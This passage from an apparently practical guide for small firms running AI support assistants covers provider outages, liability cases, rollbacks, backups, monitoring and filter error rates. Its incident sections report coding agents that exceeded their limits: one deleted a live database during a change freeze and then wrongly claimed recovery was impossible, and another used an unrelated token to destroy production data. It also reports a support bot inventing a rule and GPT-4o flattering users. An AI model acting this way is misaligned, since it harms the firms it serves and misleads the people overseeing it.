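Providers sometimes change or remove a service on purpose. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026, and any product still using it would have stopped making videos that day. Providers normally announce these dates in advance, which is another reason for two people to read the provider's emails. The example firm can put each date in its calendar and start testing a replacement at least a month earlier, since the comparison takes time and the new model may do worse on questions the help pages don't answer.

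A change of terms can stop a product just as suddenly. Anthropic's API rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from an organization that has not turned on the 30-day retention the model requires. A firm should therefore test a new model from its production account before releasing the change, because a test from a colleague's personal account would not reveal this problem.

Where the provider allows it, a firm can pin a model version by requesting one exact version instead of the newest. Pinning prevents some surprises, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 faults, which came from the servers and software around the model.

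### Who pays for a false answer

The best-known case on who answers for an AI system's failures points to the deployer rather than the provider. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because it did not allow claims after travel.

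In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) quotes tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

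The example firm is in much the same position with its 60-day promise. If all 140 affected customers returned a $40 kettle, honoring the promise would cost $5,600. The firm would have no argument for recovering that money from its model provider, because the model correctly repeated the firm's own page.

*Moffatt* is a limited precedent because the tribunal handles small claims in one Canadian province and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved only the customer and the airline, so it did not settle whether a deployer can pass the cost on to a supplier. That depends largely on the contract between the deployer and the supplier.

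Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. A customer of the example firm may have one too, and if the firm has already deleted its log, it cannot show what was said before or after the part in the screenshot. This is another reason to keep the text until most complaints have arrived.

A later case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, shows how hard it can be to hold a model provider liable. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT can be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters had also shown no loss. The two cases are not directly comparable, because Walters sued for defamation and Moffatt for misleading advice to a customer. But a similar warning may not protect a deployer, since customers have good reason to rely on a shop's answer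 about its own refunds.

### What legislation adds

Legislators in the European Union and California have also given some deployers specific duties, but most of these do not apply to a small support assistant.

| Rule | Who it covers | Applies from | The example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Not covered |
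| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Among others, companies that put their own chatbot into service | 2 August 2026 | Covered if it serves people in the EU |
| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 | Not covered |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs | 1 January 2026 | Not covered |

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the main areas. Most small chatbots fall outside these areas, but a small firm can enter one without buying anything new, for example if it starts using its rented model to rank job applicants.

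Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, sets out the main duties for deployers of high-risk systems under Article 26:

- assign people with the right training and authority to oversee the system
- monitor it according to the supplier's instructions
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- if use may pose a risk, suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay
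- report a serious incident immediately, starting with the supplier

Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organizations, found that many read the long list of supplier duties and concluded that monitoring was the vendor's job. Few could have produced, within a week, a record of how they used each system. A dozen clients are a small sample, and Sharma's business benefits from the concern, but Sharma is right that monitoring is not only the vendor's job, since Article 26 puts its duties on the deployer.

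Deployers must keep only the logs "under their control," so a firm that buys a finished assistant may have nothing to keep if only the vendor holds the logs. The firm still has to monitor the system. Anyone buying a high-risk system should therefore secure access to the logs before signing.

When Sharma wrote, these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. Cooley reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, also gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses that the Act lists. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

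**Telling people that they are talking to AI.** Article 50 is more relevant to small chatbots. Among other things, it requires a chatbot's "provider" to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act uses "provider" differently from software companies. A company that builds an assistant on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name can be the provider of that assistant, so the example firm can't leave this duty to the company that made the model.

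SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. For most support assistants, one sentence at the top of the chat window telling users they are talking to an AI is enough. It is better not to sign replies with a human name, as Cursor's assistant did with "Sam".

**Reaching a person in California.** AB 1609 covers only businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), when a customer asks for a person during business hours, a company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. It must not present its chatbot as human. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue under this law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027,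 according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

A three-person firm could not promise customers a person within 15 minutes, but it could offer an appointment. A "call me back" button that leads to a call on the next working day would help customers the assistant can't understand and bring in complaints they might otherwise never make. An older California law with no revenue threshold already bans using a bot to mislead people about whether it is human in order to sell them something.

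**Companion chatbots.** California's companion-chatbot law has no size threshold either. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue.

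The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the kettle assistant as long as the assistant only answers customers' questions about kettles. A charity that offers lonely people a friendly chatbot to talk to every evening should get legal advice before launching it, however few staff the charity has.

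## Rolling back, falling back and switching off

When an assistant starts giving bad answers, a firm can often stop the harm before it understands the cause. A *rollback* returns the system to an earlier version that worked. A *fallback* is a simpler service, such as a static page or a person answering questions, that takes over while the assistant is off. An *off switch* only stops the assistant or one of its tools, so if the firm switches off the assistant without a fallback, customers have nothing to use in its place.

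### Matching the response to the failure

| Failure | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers got worse after a change | Rollback | The previous version worked |
| The model provider is down | Fallback | Every version of the assistant needs the provider |
| A customer sees someone else's data, or gets dangerous advice | Off switch, with the fallback in place | Each further reply could do serious harm |
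| A tool cancels the wrong orders | Off switch for that tool | The assistant can still answer questions |
| A thief is using the firm's key | Disable the key at the provider | The thief's requests never pass through the firm's software |
| A help page has gone out of date | Remove the page | The previous version probably contains the same page |

Nobody had changed the product before the kettle error appeared, so returning to the previous day's version would have restored the same expired page. A rollback works only when a change caused the fault, which is one reason it fixed just 15.2 percent of the incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft.

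An off switch has to work from a phone and outside working hours. The easiest way to build one is to add a setting that the product's software checks before every reply, with a separate setting for each tool that can make changes. A firm that buys a finished assistant should ask whether it can pause the assistant without the vendor's help. If not, the firm can at least remove the chat window from its website.

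### What has to go back together

A support assistant's behavior depends on its model version, system prompt, help pages, tool permissions and filter settings. To restore Monday's assistant, the firm has to know what all five were on Monday. It can record them in a numbered *release*, a short file that names the version of each part. Here are two invented releases from the example firm:

| Part | Release 46 | Release 47 |
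|---|---|---|
| Model | rented-model, August 2026 version | Same |
| System prompt | support-33 | support-34 |
| Help pages | Set of 23 November | Same |
| Tool permissions | Look up orders; refund up to $100 | Same |
| Filter settings | Standard | Same |

If the software reads the current release number from one setting, rolling back means changing 47 to 46.

Restoring one part alone can create a new fault. If the firm had renamed its order-lookup tool when it introduced the new prompt, the old prompt would refer to a tool that no longer existed. Much larger companies have similar mismatches. OpenAI (2026) traced errors in ChatGPT and its API on 25 July to an incompatible configuration update, which disrupted an internal service that logins and other functions needed. An outage earlier that month had a simpler fix. A change to traffic routing had overloaded part of the capacity behind ChatGPT's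 website, and OpenAI (2026) reports that engineers put the old configuration back and restored service about 40 minutes after the trouble began.

The model entry is reliable only if the firm pins an exact version. If the entry names whatever model is newest, release 46 will combine the old prompt with a model nobody has tested it with.

Help pages and tool permissions need more care, because some of their changes should be kept after a rollback. If the firm raised its delivery price on 24 November, restoring the pages from 23 November will bring back the old price. If it lowered the refund limit after someone abused it, an older release may restore the higher limit. After a rollback, someone has to read the list of changes and reapply the new facts and the stricter permissions. The number to reapply grows with the age of the release, from a few after one day to perhaps dozens after three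 months.

### A bad prompt change

An employee of the example firm thinks the assistant is long-winded and adds "Answer in one sentence" to the prompt. The assistant still passes the fixed test set, because the refund test checks only that the reply gives 30 days and no other period. But the firm refunds only unused items, and the shorter replies leave that out.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
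| 10:00 | The employee puts release 47 live |
| 11:40 | A customer presses the report button, because the assistant agreed to a return but the returns form rejects a used kettle |
| 11:52 | A colleague reads the report and opens the conversation |
| 11:55 | The log shows that the model received the correct help page, including the condition, and that it used prompt 34 |
| 11:57 | The colleague checks the list of changes and sees that prompt 34 went live at 10:00 |
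| 12:01 | The colleague sets the release back to 46 |
| 12:03 | The colleague asks the refund question five times in the live chat, and all five replies include the condition |
| 12:06 | The colleague checks the log and finds prompt 33 in every new entry |
| 12:10 | The colleague tells the rest of the firm and writes to the customer |

At 11:57, the colleague doesn't yet know that the new line caused the omission, but the timing makes it likely. A version that worked on Monday is safe to return to, so it makes sense to roll back first and investigate afterwards. If the replies at 12:03 had still left out the condition, the colleague could have sent refund questions to the contact form and kept looking.

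Release 47 was live for 121 minutes. Nobody read the complaint for the first 112, and the repair took the other nine, so a faster rollback would save very little. Reading ten conversations one hour after the change would probably save more, because a one-sentence limit affects almost every reply.

The firm had about 42 conversations in those two hours. Reading them all takes 84 minutes and is worthwhile because the shorter replies may also have left out conditions on other subjects. The firm also adds a question about used items to the fixed test set. If the employee had made the change at five on a Friday afternoon, staff might not have seen the report until nine on Monday, after about 1,300 conversations. A small firm should therefore make changes early in the day and early in the week.

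### What a rollback cannot restore

**Models.** A firm can pin a model version only while the provider offers it. On 12 June 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to support compliance with a US export control directive. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the AWS notice, and Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's. Fable 5 was back in service by 7 July, when Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) listed it among those affected. During the suspension, even firms that had pinned Fable 5 could not use it. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, so a firm that had already tested its assistant on that model could have switched the same day.

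Before a model's announced retirement date, the firm can pair the old prompt with a model that will remain available, run the fixed test set, and save that pairing as its new fallback release.

A chat product normally sends the earlier messages along with each new question. If a customer was mid-chat at 12:01, the incomplete refund answer is still in that conversation, and the restored assistant may build on it. The firm can end open chats when it rolls back and ask customers to start again.

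Some assistants also store notes about a user between visits, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat as a separate weak point. If a faulty release saved "customer may return used items", the restored release could still read that note a month later. Each note therefore needs a date and a release number, so that the firm can find and delete the faulty release's notes. The example firm avoids the problem by storing no such notes.

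Rolling back an AI system does not undo actions it has already taken, such as issuing a refund, sending an email or canceling an order whose items the warehouse has since restocked. Someone has to go through the logged tool calls and correct the effects of each one. Deleted data may be impossible to recover, as two small companies feared after using coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's behalf.

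### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools build software from plain-English instructions. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

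The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. An agent's account of what can be recovered is model output like any other, so the firm should check the documentation and try the rollback. Replit said afterwards that it was automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback and building a planning-only mode for the agent.

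The second case came nine months later, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the product. The agent had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

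To do that, the agent used a secret token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting company. Founder Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one request deleted the live database in nine seconds. The backups appeared to be gone too, because Railway kept them with the volume. PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old.

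The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars whose bookings had been deleted. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether the data was recoverable.

Crane wrote that account before Railway recovered the database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the company keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and that a fault had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make it obvious which to pick. Both say the request had no undo, although the same action in Railway's dashboard could be reversed within 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026)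 announced the same 48-hour window for requests sent by software.

Other firms should not expect a similar rescue. A children's science education business asked for the same help on Railway's forum, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command erased data inside its database. It was told that its situation was very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

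A firm therefore needs a copy of its important data in a different account, and no agent should have the password to that account. How often the firm makes the copy determines how much data it can lose. If it backs up every midnight, a deletion at 3 p.m. would erase 15 hours of data. Some hosts also offer point-in-time recovery, which saves a continuous record of changes and can restore the database to its state just before the deletion. The example firm could tolerate losing 15 hours of chat logs, but probably not 15 hours of orders.

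Both cases also show that approval has to be enforced outside the model. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent, but both were only text for a model to read. A login that lacks permission to delete the live database is a much stronger control. For a support assistant, the equivalent is a tool that can only request a cancellation, which the firm's software carries out after a person confirms it.

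Approving every action would take too long, and people who approve a hundred things a day stop reading them. A better approach is to reserve approval for irreversible actions and delay the others. Abdelwahab's rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". If the example firm's software held each cancellation for an hour before sending it to the warehouse, a customer who got an unexpected confirmation email would have time to object.

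### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A rollback can be slow even when the old version is intact. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it flattered users excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas.

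Before release, the model did well on saved test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the users' positive reaction.

One of the changes had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. OpenAI used such ratings to judge the trial too, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it. OpenAI also found that the product's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.

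By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced the problem quickly, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). About four days passed between the full release and the full reversal.

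OpenAI's order of work is worth copying because a small deployer can often change its prompt within minutes, while restoring an older model or a set of documents may take longer. But the prompt change is itself untested, so it should be a stopgap.

### Releasing to a few customers first

A *gradual release* gives the new version to a small share of customers before everyone else. The example firm could send 10 percent of its traffic, or 50 conversations a day, to the new release. The software should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that nobody gets different versions on different visits. It should also record the release number in the log.

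At this scale, a trial cannot measure a modest rise in faults. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations that someone has labeled as good or faulty. If the old version has a fault rate of 2 percent, that gives:

| New fault rate | Conversations in each group | Days to collect at 50 a day | Time to read both groups |
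|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 1,140 | 23 | 76 hours |
| 10% | About 135 | 3 | 9 hours |
| 20% | About 45 | 1 | 3 hours |

Labeling the outputs is a bigger obstacle than waiting for them. At two hours a week, the firm would need 38 weeks to finish 76 hours of labeling, and by then it would have changed the product again. A one-week trial that showed no difference would not be enough evidence that the new version was just as good.

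Gradual release is still worth doing because it limits how many customers get a bad version. If a new release got 20 percent of conversations wrong, it would produce about ten faulty conversations on the first day instead of 100. Finding such a fault takes much less reading than measuring how common it is. Reading 25 of the trial conversations would almost certainly reveal it, and would give a 72 percent chance of seeing a fault that affected 5 percent of conversations.

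A reasonable routine for the example firm is to run a change at 10 percent for two days and read 25 conversations. The GPT-4o trial shows why ratings should not replace the reading. Even in a small trial, customers should not be used to test something dangerous, so a charity that changes how its chatbot answers people in crisis should try the change on staff first.

### When the provider goes down

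On 3 September 2026, three large providers had outages at the same time, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. These times are in UTC:

| Provider | Began | Ended | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13:23 | 16:16 | Claude's website, API and coding tools |
| SpaceXAI | 13:30 | 17:07 | Grok's website, apps and API |
| OpenAI | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |

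The times come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its Memphis computing center and apologized to affected "compute partners", but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

A firm that used Claude and kept OpenAI as a backup would have had a working backup for the first 80 minutes. It is unclear whether the backup would have worked after that, because OpenAI named only ChatGPT and Codex in its status entry, while an automatic summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) also lists APIs. A firm whose backup was Grok would have gained almost nothing. CircleID points out more broadly that separate failures happening at the same time can hurt a firm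 with a backup as much as a shared failure.

Switching to another model from the same provider might have helped. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) preserves Anthropic's list of affected models, which contained versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but none of Sonnet or Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models. This kind of fallback is easy to set up, but it fails whenever the whole platform does.

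Shorter outages are routine. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46 percent uptime for the Claude API over the 90 days to 26 August. That leaves nearly 12 hours of downtime, which would affect about 240 of the example firm's conversations if every request failed. On 23 July, OpenAI's API returned errors during part of a period of almost seven hours, after network maintenance went wrong at a supplier (OpenAI, 2026). Service recovered and then failed again. The same thing happened in the outage two days later, so a firm should keep its fallback ready after the first successful reply.

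For the example firm, a contact form beside a page of common answers is a better fallback than a second provider, which would need its own tested prompt, its own key and its own hard limit. To be useful, the form and page have to meet a few conditions:

- They work without the model provider, and preferably without the server that runs the assistant.
- They appear automatically after two failed requests or a 30-second wait, and when a hard limit cuts the assistant off.
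- The person who updates the help pages also updates the page of answers, or it will end up promising 60-day refunds.
- The form gives a reply time that the firm can keep, and a named person reads what arrives.

A three-hour outage would affect about 63 conversations. If the page covered half of the questions, the firm would have about 30 messages left to answer, which would take about two hours at four minutes each. An organization whose users can't wait until the next day, such as a helpline, needs a person to answer the phone instead.

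### A 15-minute drill

A firm should not rely on a rollback it has never tried. The rollback may depend on a saved prompt, an available model, matching tools, a working login and a person who knows the steps. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of being ready, all five will be ready only 77 percent of the time. A rehearsal would have shown PocketOS that its newest usable backup was three months old, which it instead learned during an emergency. A rehearsal would also have shown Lemkin that his rollback worked, and he nearly gave up on it.

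The example firm can hold a drill every three months, at a quiet time of day. The person who normally makes changes watches but doesn't help, and a colleague follows the written instructions:

| Minutes | Task | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Switch the assistant off from a phone | The contact form appears, and a test message reaches the mailbox |
| 3–7 | Switch it back on with the previous release | Five questions from the fixed test set get acceptable answers |
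| 7–9 | Look up those five replies in the log | All the versions match the release file |
| 9–11 | Return to the current release | The same five questions pass |
| 11–13 | Give a test copy of the assistant an invalid key, to imitate an outage | The contact form appears without anyone's help |
| 13–15 | Write down the time taken and anything that failed | Someone has a date for fixing each problem |

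About five customers will see the contact form or the older release during the drill, and four drills a year take an hour in total. If the colleague has to ask for a password or a missing step, the drill has failed, because the same thing would happen when the usual person is on holiday.

Restoring a backup takes longer, so the firm can rehearse this separately once a year. It should read the host's instructions first, because a careless rehearsal could destroy other backups. Railway, for example, warns that restoring one of its volume backups removes any newer ones. Loading a separate copy of the data into an empty database is safer, and the firm can check the result by looking for yesterday's last order.

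## Telling useful monitoring from monitoring for show

A firm can list a rollback it has never tried among its safeguards, and the list will look the same whether or not the rollback works. *Monitoring theater* is a practice that looks like monitoring but would not change what anyone does when a real failure occurs. It wastes part of a small deployer's two hours a week and leaves the staff believing that someone is watching.

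### Where the idea comes from

The name adapts "security theater", a term that Popik's *Security Theater* traces to a 2003 book by the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), Schneier uses it for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer, such as posting National Guard troops with unloaded guns in American airports after the September 2001 attacks.

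Schneier thinks security theater is sometimes worthwhile. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital that puts radio tags on newborns to prevent abductions. Only about one American baby in 375,000 is abducted, so the tags mainly reassure parents, whose fear is out of proportion to the risk. Schneier considers that reassurance worth the low cost. His argument doesn't apply well to monitoring, because a firm that hears few complaints about its assistant is more likely to be too confident than too afraid.

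Schneier's definition is about how people feel, but whether monitoring is theater depends on what people would do with the results, so a firm can practice monitoring theater while sincerely believing that its monitoring is useful.

### Practices that resemble theater

Weak monitoring can find a failure but often doesn't. If a fault affects one conversation in a thousand, someone who reads 50 conversations a week has about a 5 percent chance each week of reading an affected one, and reading more would raise that chance. More effort doesn't improve monitoring that is only for show. Someone could check a chart of conversation counts every hour and never learn that the assistant was quoting the wrong refund period.

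Other practices exist to satisfy the law. A deployer that has to keep logs for six months meets that duty even if nobody reads them. Keeping the logs is monitoring for show only if the deployer also counts it as a way of noticing failures.

A deterrent discourages people from causing a failure. A notice that staff read some conversations may stop a user from asking a homework helper to write threats, even in a week when nobody reads any. The firm should judge the notice by whether misuse falls, although a small product may have too little misuse to measure. The notice doesn't prevent failures that users don't cause, such as an expired help page.

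### A four-part test

To test a practice, a firm can choose one specific failure and ask:

1. Would the failure change what the practice shows?
2. Would a named person see the change?
3. Would that person see it in time to prevent most of the harm?
4. Could that person act on it?

A practice that doesn't pass all of these tests for a given failure is only for show against that failure, though it may be useful against another. A hard limit works without a person, so the firm only has to ask whether the software would detect the failure and stop the system in time.

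The spend alerts in the €54,000 case show why monitoring has to be tested against a specific failure. They failed only on the third question, because they arrived hours late. An equally slow alert would have worked well against the search crawler that cost Yue $20 a day, since a few hours' delay would have cost only a few dollars.

### Ten incidents and nine practices

The table below applies the test to ten incidents from earlier sections. It assumes that a deployer used each practice in the form those sections describe, with a weekly sample of 50 conversations and a report channel that leads to a person. The written policy is a document that no software enforces. The entries are judgments based on published accounts, and they have these meanings:

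- *Caught*: the practice would probably have revealed or stopped the failure before most of the harm.
- *Limited*: it might have missed the failure, or would have prevented only part of the harm.
- *Too late*: it would have helped only after most of the harm.
- *No effect*: it would have made no real difference.

| Incident | Unread logs | Sample review | Fixed tests | Spend alert | Hard limit | Report channel | Output filter | Rollback | Written policy |
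|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's false refund rule | Too late | Limited | Limited | No effect | No effect | Too late | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cursor's invented login rule | Too late | Too late | Limited | No effect | No effect | Caught | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tessa's diet advice | Too late | Limited | Caught | No effect | No effect | Limited | Limited | Limited | No effect |
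| Emma misunderstanding callers | Too late | Caught | Limited | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Chat & Ask AI's open database | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The €54,000 stolen key | No effect | No effect | No effect | Too late | Caught | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
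| Yue's $600 crawler bill | Too late | Limited | No effect | Caught | Caught | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| PocketOS's deleted database | Too late | Too late | No effect | No effect | No effect | Too late | No effect | Limited | No effect |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Too late | Limited | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | Limited | No effect |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | Too late | Limited | Limited | No effect | No effect | Limited | No effect | No effect | No effect |

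Several of these entries are debatable. Unread logs are marked "too late" in most rows because they become useful once something else reveals a problem, as they did in the kettle case. "No effect" is generous for Chat & Ask AI, where the stored conversations themselves leaked.

The fixed tests are rated "caught" for Tessa because an eating disorder charity should obviously ask its chatbot about losing weight before the public does. An airline has many rules, so it could much more easily overlook a question about claiming a bereavement fare after travel. No list of questions to the assistant would have revealed Chat & Ask AI's open database, but trying to read the database as an outsider would have.

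Cursor's failure counts as "caught" only if the complaint reaches a person. Cursor's complaint channel led to the AI model that had invented the rule, so for that failure the channel was only for show.

The hard limit is rated "caught" for the stolen key on the assumption that the provider's cap takes effect within minutes, as described. Some customers say it did not.

Reading conversations would probably have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, but OpenAI released the update even though its expert testers had doubts. A perceptive reviewer who can't delay a release still fails the last question of the test.

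A rollback gives the person who notices a failure some way to act, but it can't reveal the failure, so its best possible entry is "limited". At PocketOS, restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have brought back the data, so the entry assumes the firm also had a recent backup in a separate account.

### How often filters are wrong

An output filter can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated filters on the same items, about half of them harmful. Among the general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, and OLMo 2 7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. The dedicated filters flagged fewer harmless items on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four types of harm, which explains some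 of its misses.

A filter's error rates also depend on the topic. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical questions and 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. A smaller version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6 percent of the dangerous questions and 7.4 percent of the ordinary ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46 percent of the dangerous questions and 0.2 percent of the ordinary ones.

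A firm can often catch more harmful text by accepting more false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), in which developers tested their own filter against others, set each filter to flag no more than 5 percent of safe items. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests, and the next best caught 66.1 percent.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the example firm's conversations contains a harmful request, or 3.5 a week. If the published rates applied to its customers, the firm would get these results:

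| Filter | Harmful requests caught each week | False alarms each week | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool (46% caught, 0.2% false alarms) | 1.6 | 7 | About 19% |
| Iris Content Guard (78.6% caught, 5% false alarms) | 2.8 | 175 | Under 2% |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the filters. The table does show that a 5 percent false-alarm rate is too high for a three-person firm if someone has to read every flag. If the filter blocked messages automatically, 175 customers a week would have trouble getting an answer to an innocent question.

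These filters look for harmful content, not false statements. Detectors for false statements exist, but they also raise many false alarms. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper about a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, describes running a purpose-built detector on 2,989 answers. The detector caught almost all the false statements, but only 36 to 57 percent of its flags were correct, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. The researchers had a second model recheck every flag.

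None of the ten incidents in the table involved the threats or hateful text that filters mainly detect. A filter might have helped only in the Tessa incident, and even there, most filters would not have flagged ordinary diet advice. But for a homework helper used by teenagers, a filter that alerts a person could pass all four parts of the test.

### Dashboards, ratings and annual reviews

A dashboard without an owner fails because no named person sees when its metrics change. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens, but participants in the NIST workshops raised the question of responsibility. Rao and colleagues quote one who asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

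Having an owner may not be enough. Participants in the same report raised two problems. The *streetlight effect* is the tendency to look where data is easy to get. For example, a dashboard may show response times because software records them automatically. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If the example firm set a target for reducing how many customers ask for a person, someone might meet it by making the button harder to find.

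A simple remedy is to write a name, a threshold and an action beside each number on the dashboard. The firm can delete any number for which it cannot supply all three.

Average ratings usually fail on the first question, because a rare fault barely moves them. If 5 percent of the example firm's customers rated their conversation, on average fewer than one of the roughly 16 people affected by the kettle error each week would leave a rating. The average also depends on who responds, and one workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

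An annual review catches most product faults too late. A fault that begins at a random point in the year goes unreviewed for six months on average. At the kettle error's rate of 0.44 percent, it would affect about 400 conversations in that time. Annual reviews suit matters that change slowly, such as who still has a login or what a vendor's contract allows. Anything else is better reviewed after a relevant event than on a fixed date. If the example firm gives its assistant a new tool in February, it should review the permissions then rather than wait until December.

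### Sign-off by a person who cannot check

Many organizations rely on a person to approve an AI system's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people do this. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, and on two it failed a visible check. On the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

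Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is correct.

Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, but a quick approval is still a reason to suspect that the reviewer missed something.

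Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. If the pattern holds, a clerk who catches one wrong refund and then approves dozens of correct ones may no longer be careful enough to catch the next wrong one.

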